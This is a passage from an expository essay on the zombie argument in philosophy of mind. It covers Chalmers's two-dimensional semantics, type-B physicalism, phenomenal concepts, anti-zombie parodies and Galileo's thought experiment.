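One answer is that we made up the idea of an undetectable being, including its lack of any effect on its surroundings. But we didn't make up pain; we learned the word from people with stubbed toes and burnt fingers. We can't settle by stipulation whether pain can exist separately from everything going on in their bodies.

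## From conceivability to possibility

Even if the idea of a zombie contains no contradiction, the zombie argument still needs its second premise, that if zombies are conceivable, they are possible. The standard counterexample to this kind of step is water. We can conceive of water not being H2O, but Saul Kripke convinced most philosophers that water could not have been anything else. "Water" names the stuff in our lakes and taps, and when we ask how water might have been, we are asking about that stuff. Since that stuff is H2O, nothing else would have been water. "Water is H2O" is an a posteriori necessity, a truth that could not have been otherwise but that people had to discover by observation.

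Type-B physicalists think that "if P, then Q" is the same sort of truth as "water is H2O". Chalmers argues that it can't be, and starts by examining what people conceive of when they conceive that water is not H2O.

### Lakes full of XYZ

Hilary Putnam imagined a liquid, XYZ, that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. We can imagine a world where XYZ fills the lakes and the only H2O is in a few laboratory bottles. There are two ways to ask what the word "water" refers to in that world.

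You can suppose that our own world turns out this way, and that chemists announce tomorrow that all the earlier tests were faulty and our lakes contain XYZ. You should then conclude that water is XYZ. Alternatively, you can take it as settled that our lakes contain H2O and ask what would have been true if XYZ had filled them instead. You should then say that there would have been no water in the lakes, only in the bottles.

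Chalmers says that a word has a *primary intension*, which gives what it picks out in each world if we suppose that world to be ours, and a *secondary intension*, which gives what it picks out in each world once the facts about our own world are fixed. For "water", the possibilities are these:

| | In a world where H2O fills the lakes | In a world where XYZ fills the lakes |
|---|---|---|
| If our lakes contain H2O, "water" picks out | H2O | H2O |
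| If our lakes contain XYZ, "water" picks out | XYZ | XYZ |

Our lakes contain H2O, so the top row gives the secondary intension. The primary intension is the diagonal from top left to bottom right, where we treat each world as our own. "Water is H2O" is necessary because it is true all along the top row. Nobody could know it by reasoning alone, though, since it is false at the bottom right.

Chalmers calls a statement *1-possible* if its primary intension is true in some possible world, and *2-possible* if its secondary intension is. "Water is not H2O" is 1-possible but not 2-possible. People who conceive that water is not H2O have a possible world in mind, the one with XYZ in its lakes. They are mistaken only if they say that water is not H2O in that world, considered as a way things might have been. "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" is also 1-possible but not 2-possible. Hesperus and Phosphorus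 are old names for the evening star and the morning star, both of which are Venus. Anyone who conceives that they are different has in mind a possible world where one body appears in the evening and another in the morning.

Chalmers thinks all of Kripke's examples fit this pattern. They refute the claim that whatever is conceivable is 2-possible, but not the claim he relies on, that whatever is ideally conceivable is 1-possible.

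### Why pain is different

A physicalist might try to explain zombies away in the same way. People who conceive of heat without molecular motion are imagining a possible world where something else causes the sensation of heat, and their only mistake is to call it heat. Perhaps people who conceive of zombies have also misdescribed a possibility that is compatible with physicalism.

Kripke argued that we can explain away the apparent possibility of heat without its physical basis, but not the apparent possibility of a brain state without pain. Heat is distinct from the feeling of heat, since a stove is hot even if nobody touches it, and a person with a fever can feel hot in a cold room. When someone seems to conceive of heat without its physical basis, we can therefore say that they imagined only the feeling. We can't say the same about pain, because pain is the feeling itself. If "C-fibre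 firing" stands for whatever brain state physicalists identify with pain, then a possible world in which C-fibres fire and nobody feels pain is a world in which C-fibres fire without pain.

Chalmers accepts this point about pain but thinks Kripke's argument relies on a false generalisation. Kripke assumed that if a true identity seems as if it might have been false, there could be someone whose situation seems exactly like ours and for whom the matching sentence *is* false. Suppose "Bill" names whatever colour quality is now at the centre of your visual field, and that quality is blue. "Bill is blue" seems as if it might have been false. But anyone whose situation seems exactly like yours is also seeing blue there, so the matching sentence is true for them. A physicalist can say that "pain is C-fibre firing" is an exception of the same kind. Primary intensions avoid this problem because they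 don't require the other person's situation to seem like yours. If it turned out that you were seeing red, you should conclude that Bill is red, so "Bill is not blue" is 1-possible.

### The two-dimensional argument

Chalmers's full argument runs:

1. "P and not Q" is conceivable.
2. If "P and not Q" is conceivable, it is 1-possible.
3. If "P and not Q" is 1-possible, then either it is 2-possible or Russellian monism is true.
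4. If "P and not Q" is 2-possible, physicalism is false.
5. So either physicalism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Line 1 means only that ideal reasoning could not rule out "P and not Q", just as it could not rule out "water is not H2O". It is not a claim about intensions. Line 2 applies the general link between conceivability and 1-possibility.

Line 4 has to be about 2-possibility, because physicalists claim that mass, charge and the other physical properties, as they actually are, could not have been arranged this way without consciousness. If "P and not Q" is true of a world when we suppose that world to be ours, that alone doesn't contradict their claim, because the world may have different properties in place of mass and charge.

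Line 3 connects 1-possibility to 2-possibility, and it depends on the intensions of P and Q. Kripke's point suggests that Q's two intensions coincide, because whatever feels like pain counts as pain whether we treat its world as ours or as hypothetical. If P's two intensions also coincide, any world that makes "P and not Q" 1-possible also makes it 2-possible. But P's intensions may differ. "Mass" may pick out whatever plays the role of mass in a world we suppose to be ours, but in a world we treat as hypothetical, it may pick out only the property that plays that role in the actual world. A world could then fit P on the first reading but have something else in place of mass. If consciousness is missing from such a world because real mass is missing, then consciousness depends on the hidden nature of physical properties, as Russellian monists believe.

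The argument still works if the two intensions of Q differ. Suppose that "pain" works like "water" and picks out a brain state through some further property, such as how the state feels. Lines 1 and 2 then imply, with the same exception for Russellian monism, that there is a possible world with all our physics but without that further property. Pain itself would be physical, but we would recognise it by a nonphysical property.

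The usual shorthand for P causes a problem. Elga (1998), in *A Conceivability Argument*, considers a shorthand version of "P and not Q", which says that the world matches the actual world in all its basic physical properties but contains no pain. This sentence is 1-possible for a reason unrelated to zombies. Suppose that a world containing only rocks is the actual world. It then matches the actual world physically, because it is the actual world, and it contains no pain. Physicalists can accept this. Elga repairs the argument by stipulating a term that refers to our world's physical properties no matter which world we suppose to be actual. The argument therefore needs either the full P, which nobody has written, or a term of this kind.

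### Strong necessities

Most type-B physicalists accept line 1 and reject line 2. The example of water doesn't justify rejecting line 2, because there is a possible world in which "water is not H2O" is true if we suppose that world to be ours. They have to say that no such world exists for "P and not Q". "If P, then Q" would then be a truth whose denial is coherent but matches no possible world on either way of evaluating it. Chalmers calls such a truth a *strong necessity*.

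Uncontroversial examples of strong necessities are hard to find. Some theists think that an omniscient being exists in every possible world but that reasoning alone cannot establish this. If they are right, "there is an omniscient being" is a strong necessity, because its denial is coherent but true in no possible world. Some philosophers think that the actual laws of nature are the only possible ones. If they mean that nothing could obey different laws, not even some substitute for mass, the laws are strong necessities too.

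Chalmers rejects both views, but adds that neither would help physicalists even if it were true. A God who exists in every possible world exists in every world with our physics, but this doesn't make God physical. Likewise, a law of nature that tied experience to brains in every possible world would still connect two different things. Physicalists need experience to be nothing over and above the physical, and a necessary connection between the two doesn't establish that.

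Mathematics may be a harder case for Chalmers. The continuum hypothesis is a claim about how many real numbers there are, and the standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it. If it is true but even ideal reasoning could not show this, it is a strong necessity. Chalmers replies that it may have no definite truth value, or that an ideal reasoner might be able to settle it. He could also give up the link between conceivability and possibility for statements that reasoning merely fails to rule out, and keep it for those that someone can positively imagine to be true. The continuum hypothesis would then no longer be a problem for him, but this helps his case about zombies only if people really imagine them and don't just stipulate that experience is absent.

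Chalmers's main argument against strong necessities concerns what possible worlds are for. A scientist investigating the laws of nature thinks about worlds with other laws, and a novelist can write a coherent story about zombies. Chalmers says we need a world for every coherent scenario to describe what such people think and what follows from it. With all these worlds and the two ways of evaluating sentences, we can account for everything Kripke noticed about water and Hesperus. Someone who believes in strong necessities has to add that only some of these worlds are *really* possible, an idea that Chalmers thinks "answers to no-one and does no work". He also asks how anyone could know which worlds those are, since if real possibility has nothing to do with coherence, there might be just one possible world, or 37.

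Elga answers that we can use a scenario to describe someone's thoughts without granting that the world could have been that way. We already have to do this for people with false mathematical beliefs. If Joe believes he lives in a zombie world, a philosopher can represent his belief with a zombie scenario and still think Joe believes something impossible. This doesn't require two grades of possibility. On Elga's view, a zombie world may be exactly as impossible as a world where two and two make five, and the difference is that we can see what is wrong with the second just by understanding it.

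Elga also explains how a coherent scenario could turn out to be impossible. We might recognise a world under one description but not under another. Suppose that a woman knows a tune by ear and has also studied its score, but can't read music well enough to hear the notes in her head. She may find it coherent that an orchestra could play the score exactly without playing the tune, though this is impossible. The physicalist can say that we likewise think of brains in one way and experiences in another, and don't notice that we are thinking of the same thing both times.

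This answers the objection that strong necessities make no sense, but the tune is an easier case than consciousness, because a better musician could work out from the score that it contains the tune. Type-B physicalists have to say that no reasoner could work out facts about experience from facts about the brain, and they need to explain why.

### Concepts that contain experiences

Most of them look for the answer in our concepts, an approach Stoljar named the "phenomenal concept strategy". A phenomenal concept is the kind you use when you think of an experience in terms of how it feels. Defenders of the strategy hold that phenomenal concepts are so unlike physical ones that we should expect to find no a priori connection between them, even if they refer to the same thing.

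Brian Loar compared phenomenal concepts to the concept a hiker might have of a cactus. She has no name for the plant and knows no botany, but she can recognise it and think "one of those". A botanist has a theoretical concept of the same species, and the hiker could not work out by thought alone that the two concepts pick out the same plant. Her concept picks out the cactus by how it looks to her. Loar thought that phenomenal concepts are special because they pick out experiences directly, so that we recognise pain by pain itself.

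Papineau emphasizes in *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts* that a phenomenal concept *uses* the experience it refers to. When you think about pain in this way, you have a pain or call up a faint version of one. Thinking about neurons doesn't involve this, so it seems to leave the pain out. But a thought can be about something without producing it, as when you think about measles without getting measles. Papineau uses the term "antipathetic fallacy" for inferring that a thought isn't about a feeling because it doesn't produce that feeling.

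Kripke asked why "pain is C-fibre firing" seems contingent, as if it were true but might have been false. Papineau's unusual answer is that it simply seems false, not contingent. Someone who mistakenly thinks that Cicero and Tully were two different Romans also thinks that "Cicero is Tully" is false in every possible world. We can explain this by explaining the mistake, without finding a possible world where the sentence is false. Papineau says that he too feels that pains are something extra to brain states, though he is convinced that they aren't.

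If Papineau is right, people find zombies possible because pain already seems distinct from the brain, rather than discovering that it is distinct by finding that zombies are possible. This is a good reply to Kripke, but it doesn't refute Chalmers's argument. Line 1 is only the claim that reasoning can't rule zombies out, which Papineau accepts, so he still has to reject line 2.

Chalmers objects that facts about our concepts can explain why zombies are conceivable without explaining why they are impossible. Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin had pointed out that we think about brains and experiences with different mental faculties. Chalmers replies that we also think about colour and shape with different faculties, and nobody infers that red squares are impossible. Against Loar, he argues that the hiker's and the botanist's concepts can pick out the same cactus because the hiker's concept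 picks it out by how it looks. Loar denies that our concept of pain works through an appearance in this way, so he loses the usual explanation of how two such different concepts could refer to one thing.

He is right that the strategy doesn't show that pain is a brain state. Its defenders mostly have other reasons to believe that, and they use the strategy to explain why pain would seem distinct from the brain even if it weren't. Nobody has a comparable reason to think that red squares are impossible.

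### A zombie argues for dualism

Balog (1999), in *Conceivability, Possibility, and the Mind-Body Problem*, tries to show that line 2 defeats itself. She assumes for the sake of argument that there is a zombie world. In that world, a zombie twin of Frank Jackson gives lectures in Oxford, as Jackson did, and argues word for word as he does:

1. If physicalism is true, every truth follows a priori from the complete physical description of the world.
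2. There are truths about conscious experience.
3. Those truths do not follow a priori from the physical description.
4. So physicalism is false.

The zombie's conclusion is wrong, because his world is purely physical by stipulation. His reasoning is valid, so at least one of his premises must be false. Balog argues that his premises are true if Jackson's are, so one of Jackson's must be false too. She rejects the first, which is a version of the link between conceivability and possibility.

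Balog needs three assumptions to get from Jackson's premises to the zombie's. The first is that the zombie means what Jackson means, except by words for experience. The second is that the zombie's words for experience refer to states of his own brain. The third is that whether a truth is a priori depends on the role its concepts play in reasoning, which is the same for Jackson and the zombie. The second assumption is the most contentious. Balog defends it by arguing that zombies use the word "headache" very successfully. A zombie says he has a headache, takes an aspirin and feels "better", and a particular brain state is present whenever he says he has one. If the word refers to nothing, zombies are massively deluded about their own lives.

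In *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, Chalmers (2006) accepts that zombies are deluded. He imagines two zombies arguing about whether anyone is conscious in a sense that goes beyond what brains do. He and the type-B physicalists agree that the answer is yes in our world, but he thinks that in the zombie world the zombie who says no is right. The zombie Jackson's second premise is therefore false, and the failure of his argument has no bearing on Jackson's.

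Balog anticipated resistance to her zombies, so she also offered a case without them. She imagines yogis, conscious people who can detect one of their own brain states directly, without any accompanying feeling and without knowing how they do it. They call the state "flurg". A yogi couldn't deduce that a flurg has occurred from a complete physical description of the world, or even from one that included everyone's experiences. By Jackson's reasoning, flurgs should then be something over and above the physical facts and the experiences, even though a flurg is just a brain state.

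Chalmers replies that "flurg" probably means whatever state normally triggers the yogis' flurg-judgements. Once a yogi learns which brain state that is, she has no further question about flurgs, whereas we might learn which brain state triggers our judgements about red and still wonder why seeing red feels the way it does. Balog stipulated that the yogis apply their word directly, without any description in mind, so she can say that Chalmers has changed the case. But she concedes that yogis would probably not be tempted by dualism, because they don't seem to have any insight, even from their own point of view, into what a flurg is. We do seem to have insight into what pain is, and the yogi case doesn't show whether that insight is real.

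### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers also argues that no version of the phenomenal concept strategy can succeed. Every version attributes to us some psychological feature that is supposed to explain our odd position regarding experience, such as why Mary can't work out what red looks like. To support physicalism, the feature must itself have a physical explanation. Chalmers asks whether we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves who lack the feature.

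If we can conceive of all the physical truths (P) holding without this feature of our concepts of experience, the feature raises the same difficulty as consciousness. Someone who knew all of P still couldn't see why anyone has the feature, so the physicalist has only moved the explanatory gap from experiences to concepts.

If we can't conceive of a physical duplicate of us that lacks the feature, any zombie we conceive of has it too. But Chalmers thinks zombies would lack some of our knowledge. When Mary first sees red, she learns what it is like. Zombie Mary gains the ability to sort red things from other things, and perhaps the knowledge that she is in "this state" now. But there is nothing it is like for her to see red, so she can't learn what it is like. If both have the feature and only Mary gains the knowledge, the feature can't explain the knowledge. The argument assumes only that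 zombies are conceivable, not that they are possible, and type-B physicalists grant that they are conceivable.

Papineau accepts both options. A phenomenal concept contains a version of the experience it refers to, so we can think of the concept in two ways. We can conceive of a duplicate who lacks the concept if we think of the experience inside it in terms of how it feels, but not if we think of that experience as brain activity. Either way we are thinking of the same thing, and how we think of it doesn't change what explains it or what it explains.

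This is consistent, but it assumes that the experience is brain activity. Chalmers says that a physicalist who accepts an unexplained feature must already have a reason to deny that gaps in explanation reveal gaps in the world, and the strategy was supposed to provide that reason.

Peter Carruthers and Bénédicte Veillet attack the other half of the dilemma by denying that zombies are in a worse epistemic position than we are. They argue that zombies' beliefs about their "experiences" are about states they really have, so those beliefs can be as true and as well justified as ours, though ours are about something else. This repeats the dispute between Balog and Chalmers over what a zombie's words refer to. Murillo-Lara objects instead that zombies are the wrong test because they lack a kind of mental state that we have. If sharing our epistemic position requires having all our psychological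 attributes, no zombie could share it.

Chalmers allows that an account of phenomenal concepts can still help develop the type-B view for people who hold it on other grounds. The dilemma is a problem for a more ambitious use of the strategy, which is to convince someone who isn't yet sure that experience is physical.

### Whether an identity needs explaining

In *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem*, Chalmers answers four philosophers who give different reasons for accepting strong necessities. Papineau goes furthest of the four and thinks possibility has nothing to do with conceivability. On Kripke's view, nobody could have had different parents, so "David Papineau's father is Owen Papineau" is necessary, yet reflecting on concepts would never reveal it.

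Chalmers replies that this necessity has two parts. One is an ordinary fact about who Papineau's father is. The other is a conditional we can know by reflecting on the concept of a person: if someone has certain parents, that person could not have had others. There is no such conditional for birthplaces, so Papineau could have been born somewhere else. Chalmers thinks every a posteriori necessity breaks down into an a priori conditional and a fact that is not itself about possibility.

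Joseph Levine thinks physicalism fits this pattern. The conditional is that if pain is a certain brain state, it is necessarily that state, and the ordinary fact is that pain *is* that state. The identity explains the necessity, so the necessity is no longer an additional brute fact.

Chalmers answers that the identity is then brute, which is just as bad. Many philosophers say identities never need explaining, because there is no reason why a thing is itself. But we can explain why the clear liquid in the lakes is H2O: H2O molecules behave in ways that make a liquid clear and drinkable, and they are what the lakes contain. That explanation connects our two ways of thinking about water. Nobody has an explanation that connects how pain feels with what neurons do. Levine replies that we can have good reason to accept an identity without such an explanation. Chalmers agrees, but insists that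 the explanation must at least be possible if the identity is true.

That is a strong demand, and Levine suggests why it might fail for pain. He thinks our concept of consciousness is primitive, meaning we don't build it out of other concepts, so it has no a priori links to them. A primitive concept might still refer to a complex physical state. Chalmers objects that primitive concepts can have a priori links, as "red" does to "colour", so primitiveness alone doesn't explain the gap.

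Philip Goff proposes, as a compromise, that conceivability is a guide to possibility when all the concepts involved are *transparent*, meaning that they reveal the nature of what they refer to. A physicalist can accept this and still reject the zombie argument by saying that our concept of consciousness is *radically opaque*, meaning that it reveals nothing substantive about what it refers to. Goff does not take this option himself, because he has argued elsewhere that phenomenal concepts are transparent.

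### What would justify the step

Chalmers thinks that anyone could in principle know the link between conceivability and possibility by reasoning alone. A survey of examples can't establish this link, because consciousness could be an exception even if water, heat and Hesperus all fit. Physicalists suspect that it is one, and they point to something unusual about our concepts of consciousness. To rule out this exception without observation, a defender of line 2 needs either an account of what possibility is or an insight into what experience is.

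Chalmers attempts the first with his argument about the purpose of possible worlds. If possibility is just a matter of what we can coherently suppose, with the two ways of evaluating sentences built in, line 2 follows. But line 4 then becomes harder to accept, because a physicalist can grant that zombies are possible in this sense and still ask why our ability to suppose something coherently should show that pain and a brain state are two different things.

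The second requires our concept of pain to reveal enough about pain to rule out its being something neural. Kripke's point that anything that feels like pain is pain doesn't show this, as Papineau explains. If a phenomenal concept contains the state it refers to, it can't refer to anything else, however our world turns out. That would be true even if the state were neural and the thinker had no idea that it was. Balog's diagnosis is similar. We assume that if two concepts each pick out their object through its own nature, we must be able to tell whether they pick out the same object, and she thinks this assumption is false for pain.

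Without a justification of either kind, laboratory evidence becomes relevant to whether zombies are possible. Suppose brain states turn out to have all the effects we attribute to pain. That would be a reason to think pain is a brain state, and if it is, no physical duplicate of a person in pain could fail to be in pain. Chalmers agrees that independent reasons to believe in materialism "count for something". But he thinks a physicalist who relies on them still has to explain in what sense a scenario could be impossible if no reasoning could reveal a flaw in it.

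## Mirror-image arguments for physicalism

Physicalists can also use the principle that whatever is ideally conceivable is possible. They can imagine a physical duplicate of you that is conscious and has nothing nonphysical about it, instead of one that lacks consciousness. Frankish (2007), in *The anti-zombie argument*, calls this being an *anti-zombie*. It lives in a world that is physically identical to ours and contains nothing nonphysical. Its experiences are exactly like yours, and if physicalists are right, you are an anti-zombie yourself. Richard Brown, in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Dualism*, calls much the same being a *shombie*.

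Frankish sets out an argument for physicalism that matches the zombie argument premise by premise:

| | Zombie argument | Anti-zombie argument |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Zombies are conceivable | Anti-zombies are conceivable |
| Premise 2 | If zombies are conceivable, they are possible | If anti-zombies are conceivable, they are possible |
| Premise 3 | If zombies are possible, consciousness is not physical | If anti-zombies are possible, consciousness is physical |
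| Conclusion | Consciousness is not physical | Consciousness is physical |

The third premise on the right can move from what is merely possible to what is true of us because the anti-zombie world has exactly our physics. If that physics is enough for experience in that world, it is also enough in ours.

Zombies and anti-zombies can't both be possible:

1. Suppose an anti-zombie world is possible. It contains our physics, nothing else, and experience.
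2. Since it contains nothing else, experience in that world is part of the physics.
3. So any world with the same physics contains experience.
4. A zombie world would have the same physics and no experience, so no zombie world is possible.

If a zombie world is possible, our physics doesn't guarantee experience, so an anti-zombie world is impossible. If conceivability implies possibility, then at most one of the two worlds is ideally conceivable, though both descriptions seem coherent.

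Interactionists may object that a purely physical world would unfold differently from ours, because nonphysical minds move some of the particles in ours. Frankish replies that the two arguments also conflict when applied to a world that seems just like ours but where physical causes do whatever nonphysical minds do here.

### A necessary god

In a similar argument, Stephen Yablo pointed out that we seem able to conceive of a god who exists necessarily, and also of there being no such god. They can't both be possible, because a god who exists necessarily exists in every possible world. Other philosophers argued in the same way that we can conceive of physics *necessitating* experience. Chalmers denies that we can coherently conceive of either a necessary god or physics necessitating experience. To conceive of a necessary god, he says, you have to suppose that every possible world contains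 one even though a godless world is conceivable, which means supposing that conceivability does not imply possibility.

Frankish and Brown avoid this problem because they ask you to conceive of only one world, in which pain is a certain brain state. The necessity of this identity then follows from an argument of Kripke's. Everything is necessarily identical to itself, so pain is necessarily pain. If pain is the brain state, whatever is true of pain is true of the brain state, so the brain state is necessarily pain.

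This answers Chalmers's objection, but it doesn't show that anyone has really imagined an anti-zombie. You have to add the label "nothing nonphysical here", so Kung's complaint about unsupported labels applies to anti-zombies as much as to zombies.

### Ways out

Cortesi (2026), in *The Conceivability Wars*, lists the main responses, each of which has a physicalist version and a dualist version:

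| | Physicalist | Dualist |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | Zombies are not conceivable | Shombies are not conceivable |
| Type B | Zombies are conceivable but impossible | Shombies are conceivable but impossible |
| Type C | Zombies seem conceivable now, but future science will show that they aren't | Shombies seem conceivable now, but future science will show that they aren't |

Someone with no reason to favour either side can also suspend judgement.

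Type-B responses reject the link between conceivability and possibility, and the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer offers a reason to do so that doesn't involve minds. When particles are arranged like a chair, it seems coherent to suppose that they make up a further object, the chair, and also coherent to suppose that there are only the particles. Many philosophers think that whichever supposition is true is necessarily true. If so, the other is impossible even though it seems coherent. Not everyone will accept this example, since Chalmers has defended a view on which such questions about what exists have no objective answer.

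To keep the link between conceivability and possibility, a defender of zombies has to show that anti-zombies are incoherent. Chalmers himself wrote in 1996 that the burden of proof lies on those who call a description incoherent. Frankish argues that nobody can meet this burden in a way that helps the zombie argument. The defender can't appeal to the conceivability of zombies, because that is the point in dispute. An independent proof that no purely physical being could be conscious would refute physicalism by itself. Frankish concludes that the zombie argument is "either unsound or redundant". This is a little too harsh, because a dualist might have independent evidence against anti-zombies that falls short of proof, and the zombie argument could then add to it.

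### Is the match exact?

In *Understanding (Zombie) Conceivability Arguments* (2009), Richard Chappell objects to a different parody by Brown. Brown had imagined a "zoombie", which shares all your nonphysical properties but lacks consciousness, and concluded that dualism is false. Chappell replies that no description of a zoombie is neutral between physicalism and dualism. Physicalists think you have no nonphysical properties, so for them a zoombie is a being with neither nonphysical properties nor consciousness, which is no threat to dualism. Dualists count your experiences among your nonphysical properties, so for them a zoombie would be both conscious and not conscious. The zombie argument avoids this problem because physicalists can write P themselves without mentioning experience.

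He is right about zoombies, but shombies are different because their description uses the same P. A dualist will say that the added "and nothing else" excludes experience, but it does so only if experience is something beyond what P describes. Likewise, "P and nobody is conscious" is coherent only if experience is not already part of what P describes.

Chalmers also says that many people find it very hard to imagine consciousness being a physical process. He doesn't think this difficulty should serve as a premise against materialism, but he also doesn't let physicalists use the claim that they *can* imagine consciousness being physical. Frankish sees no reason to exclude that claim if the conceivability of zombies is allowed as a premise. He adds that the difficulty is irrelevant. It is much harder to imagine that Ronald Reagan and Freddie Mercury were one person than that they were two,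 but reasoning alone can't rule out either.

Chalmers could instead restrict his principle to what people can positively imagine, and say that this includes zombies but not shombies. Brown claims only that reasoning cannot rule shombies out, but Balog argues in *The Rise and Fall of the Mind-Body Problem* that this weaker claim is enough. The zombie argument uses only a priori premises, apart from the fact that we are conscious. If it is sound, reasoning alone can rule out purely physical minds, so if reasoning can't do this, the argument is unsound. A dualist will answer that the zombie argument is itself the reasoning that rules out purely physical minds.

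### Low priority or deadlock

Brown responds to the tie by proposing to "deprioritize" a priori arguments about physicalism. He explains in *The Problem of Zombie Minds* that he takes the idea from policing, where an offence can remain an offence while officers spend their time on other things. An ideal reasoner who knew all the science could work out whether zombies or shombies are incoherent. We know only that both *seem* conceivable, and Brown objects in *The Conceivability of Shombies* that moving from this to ideal conceivability begs the question. He thinks that by the time we know enough to reason reliably about P, scientists will already have found the answer.

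Balog considers physicalists and dualists who agree that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. Both expect the same brain states to accompany the same experiences, but physicalists say that the experience is the brain state or is realised by it, whereas dualists say that a law of nature connects the two. No experiment can decide between these views. Each side also has a principle with which to defend itself against the other. Dualists assume that conceivability implies possibility and conclude that purely physical minds are inconceivable. Physicalists assume that such minds are conceivable and conclude that conceivability does not imply possibility.

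If Balog is right, Brown needs an explanation good enough to make zombies look incoherent, and more correlations won't give him one. Chemistry arguably did this for the idea of a world with all our H2O but no water. Chalmers thinks no explanation can do this for zombies, because physics will only ever describe structure and dynamics.

Balog herself proposes that physicalism and dualism are both true. They use different concepts of property and necessity to describe one reality, and nothing in the world makes one set correct. She compares this to a dispute over wording, such as whether a man is bald. But people who disagree about baldness can at least count the man's hairs, while physicalists and dualists have no underlying facts that both could accept.

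This is fairly plausible for "possible", because a physicalist can accept zombies as coherent scenarios without thinking that the world could have been that way. It is harder to accept that pain and a brain state are one property in one vocabulary and two in another, and that neither vocabulary is better. Philosophers such as Hill and McLaughlin think physicalism is the better theory overall, partly because it needs no extra laws. Balog thinks there is no common scale for weighing the two theories' merits.

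Even so, finding zombies coherent after careful thought is not enough to refute physicalism, because people can find shombies coherent after careful thought too, and the same principle would make both possible. The tie does not support physicalism either, and it does not narrow the gap between physics and experience. Balog thinks zombies and purely physical minds both seem conceivable because our concepts of experience have so little connection with physical ones. Anyone who could deduce experience from P would find zombies incoherent, so there would be no tie.

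### What a feeling reveals

Cortesi argues that physicalists who appeal to shombies take on a commitment they should be reluctant to accept. He relies on what he calls *phenomenal essentialism*, the thesis that if you think of an experience in terms of how it feels, you can grasp what it essentially is, meaning what it could not fail to be. The thesis builds on Kripke's point that anything that feels like pain is pain.

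His argument runs roughly like this:

1. If shombies are ideally conceivable, and conceivability implies possibility, then zombies are not ideally conceivable.
2. In that case an ideal reasoner could deduce every experience from the physical facts, so experiences are nothing more than physical things or arrangements of them.
3. If phenomenal essentialism is true, the whole nature of an experience is how it feels.
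4. So the whole nature of some physical arrangements is how they feel, and people can discover it by introspection.

Cortesi expects physicalists to reject the last line, and cites David Lewis's remark that discoveries in neurophysiology can't be so easy. Physicalists would then have to give up phenomenal essentialism, which Cortesi finds extremely plausible. He asks the reader to imagine having an excruciating sensation that might not really be pain.

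Physicalists who deny that conceivability implies possibility can reject the first line. Frankish, for example, adopts that principle only to show that it leads to problems. Cortesi accepts that they can reject it, and directs his argument at type-A and type-C physicalists, including Brown, who leans towards type C.

Those physicalists can question the word "whole" in the third line. The excruciating sensation shows at most that hurting is essential to pain. Someone can likewise know that being an animal is essential to a whale without knowing whether whales are fish. Brian Cutter, in *The Inconceivability Argument*, rejects physicalism but also doubts that our concepts of experience reveal everything about its nature. Cortesi replies that even if part of pain's nature is hidden, no part of the way it *appears* is, because an appearance is nothing but how it appears. A physicalist can answer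 that the appearance is a state of the brain, and that calling it "nothing but how it appears" assumes that it isn't.

Jeff Speaks raises a related problem in his review *David Chalmers, The Character of Consciousness*. Suppose you have the same experience of red twice, a few moments apart. You might wonder whether the two were exactly alike or only very similar, and reasoning might not settle it. But if you had grasped the whole nature of each, it is hard to see what else you would need to know. Better memory might not help, since Speaks thinks the same doubt could arise about two patches of colour seen at once.

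Derk Pereboom offers a bolder reply, suggesting that introspection may present experiences as having qualities they lack (reported in Adams 2013). This would remove the conflict with physicalism, but many people will find it harder to believe than the idea that pain has an aspect they can't feel.

### Pink experiences and moving atoms

Cutter's own argument could break the tie in the dualists' favour. A shombie is conscious wholly in virtue of its physical properties, and Cutter thinks that nobody, however good at reasoning, could positively conceive of that. He argues as follows:

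1. It is inconceivable that an experience exists wholly in virtue of physical facts.
2. If this is inconceivable, it is false.
3. If it is false, physicalism is false.

"In virtue of" here means that the physical facts make up the experience, not that they cause it. We can conceive of a traffic jam existing wholly in virtue of cars slowing down behind an accident, but not of a lump of matter being pink wholly in virtue of being spherical. Cutter thinks it is just as clear that we can't conceive of the lump having an *experience* of pink in virtue of its shape. He then adds movement, causal relations between the lump's parts, and mathematical structure. None of these seems to make the experience any more conceivable, and he thinks physics describes only properties of these kinds.

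Cutter bases the second premise on the principle that if one thing really makes up another, and we can conceive of both, we can in principle conceive of the first making up the second. He knows of no plausible exception outside the study of consciousness. Schaffer's chair is not an exception, because it suggests only that we can conceive of more than is possible.

The first premise is weaker. The same series of steps gives the wrong result for life. A lump isn't alive in virtue of being spherical or changing shape, but a lump whose parts interact so that it feeds, repairs itself and reproduces is plausibly alive in virtue of those interactions. So adding causal relations can make a difference, and type-A physicalists think it does for experience. Cutter concedes that his reasoning falls "well short of conclusively establishing" the premise.

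Type-B physicalists can ask why we can't conceive of atoms making up an experience. Cutter says the usual accounts of phenomenal concepts explain why we can conceive of impossible things, when physicalists need to explain why we can't conceive of some possible ones. But Papineau's antipathetic fallacy, which makes neurons seem to leave the pain out, appears to explain this.

If Cutter's argument succeeds, it rules out shombies, but it also refutes physicalism without relying on zombies. The zombie argument would then be redundant, as Frankish predicted.

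## Armchair reasoning in science

Physicists also reason from imagined cases, and they often seem to learn something about the world. If Galileo could find out how stones fall without dropping any, perhaps a philosopher can find out about consciousness by imagining zombies. That depends on how much Galileo learned from the thought experiment itself and how much he already knew.

### Two stones and a string

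Aristotle held that heavier bodies fall faster, in proportion to their weight. Suppose a large stone falls at a speed of 8, and a stone half as heavy falls at 4. Galileo asks what happens if you tie them together:

1. The slower stone holds the faster one back, so the pair falls at less than 8.
2. The pair weighs more than the large stone alone, so it falls at more than 8. (In strict proportion to its weight, it falls at 12.)
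3. It can't do both, so Aristotle was wrong.

Many philosophers think the stones also show which theory is right. If all bodies fall at the same speed, tying two together doesn't change their speed, and the contradiction disappears.

But other theories avoid the contradiction too. Norton (1996), in *Are Thought Experiments Just What You Thought?*, imagines a nugget of gold tied to a parachute of thin gold leaf. The pair weighs more than the nugget alone but falls more slowly. This is not contradictory, because how fast a body falls depends on its shape as well as its weight. To get from "Aristotle was wrong" to "all bodies fall alike", Galileo would have to assume that a body's speed depends only on its weight.

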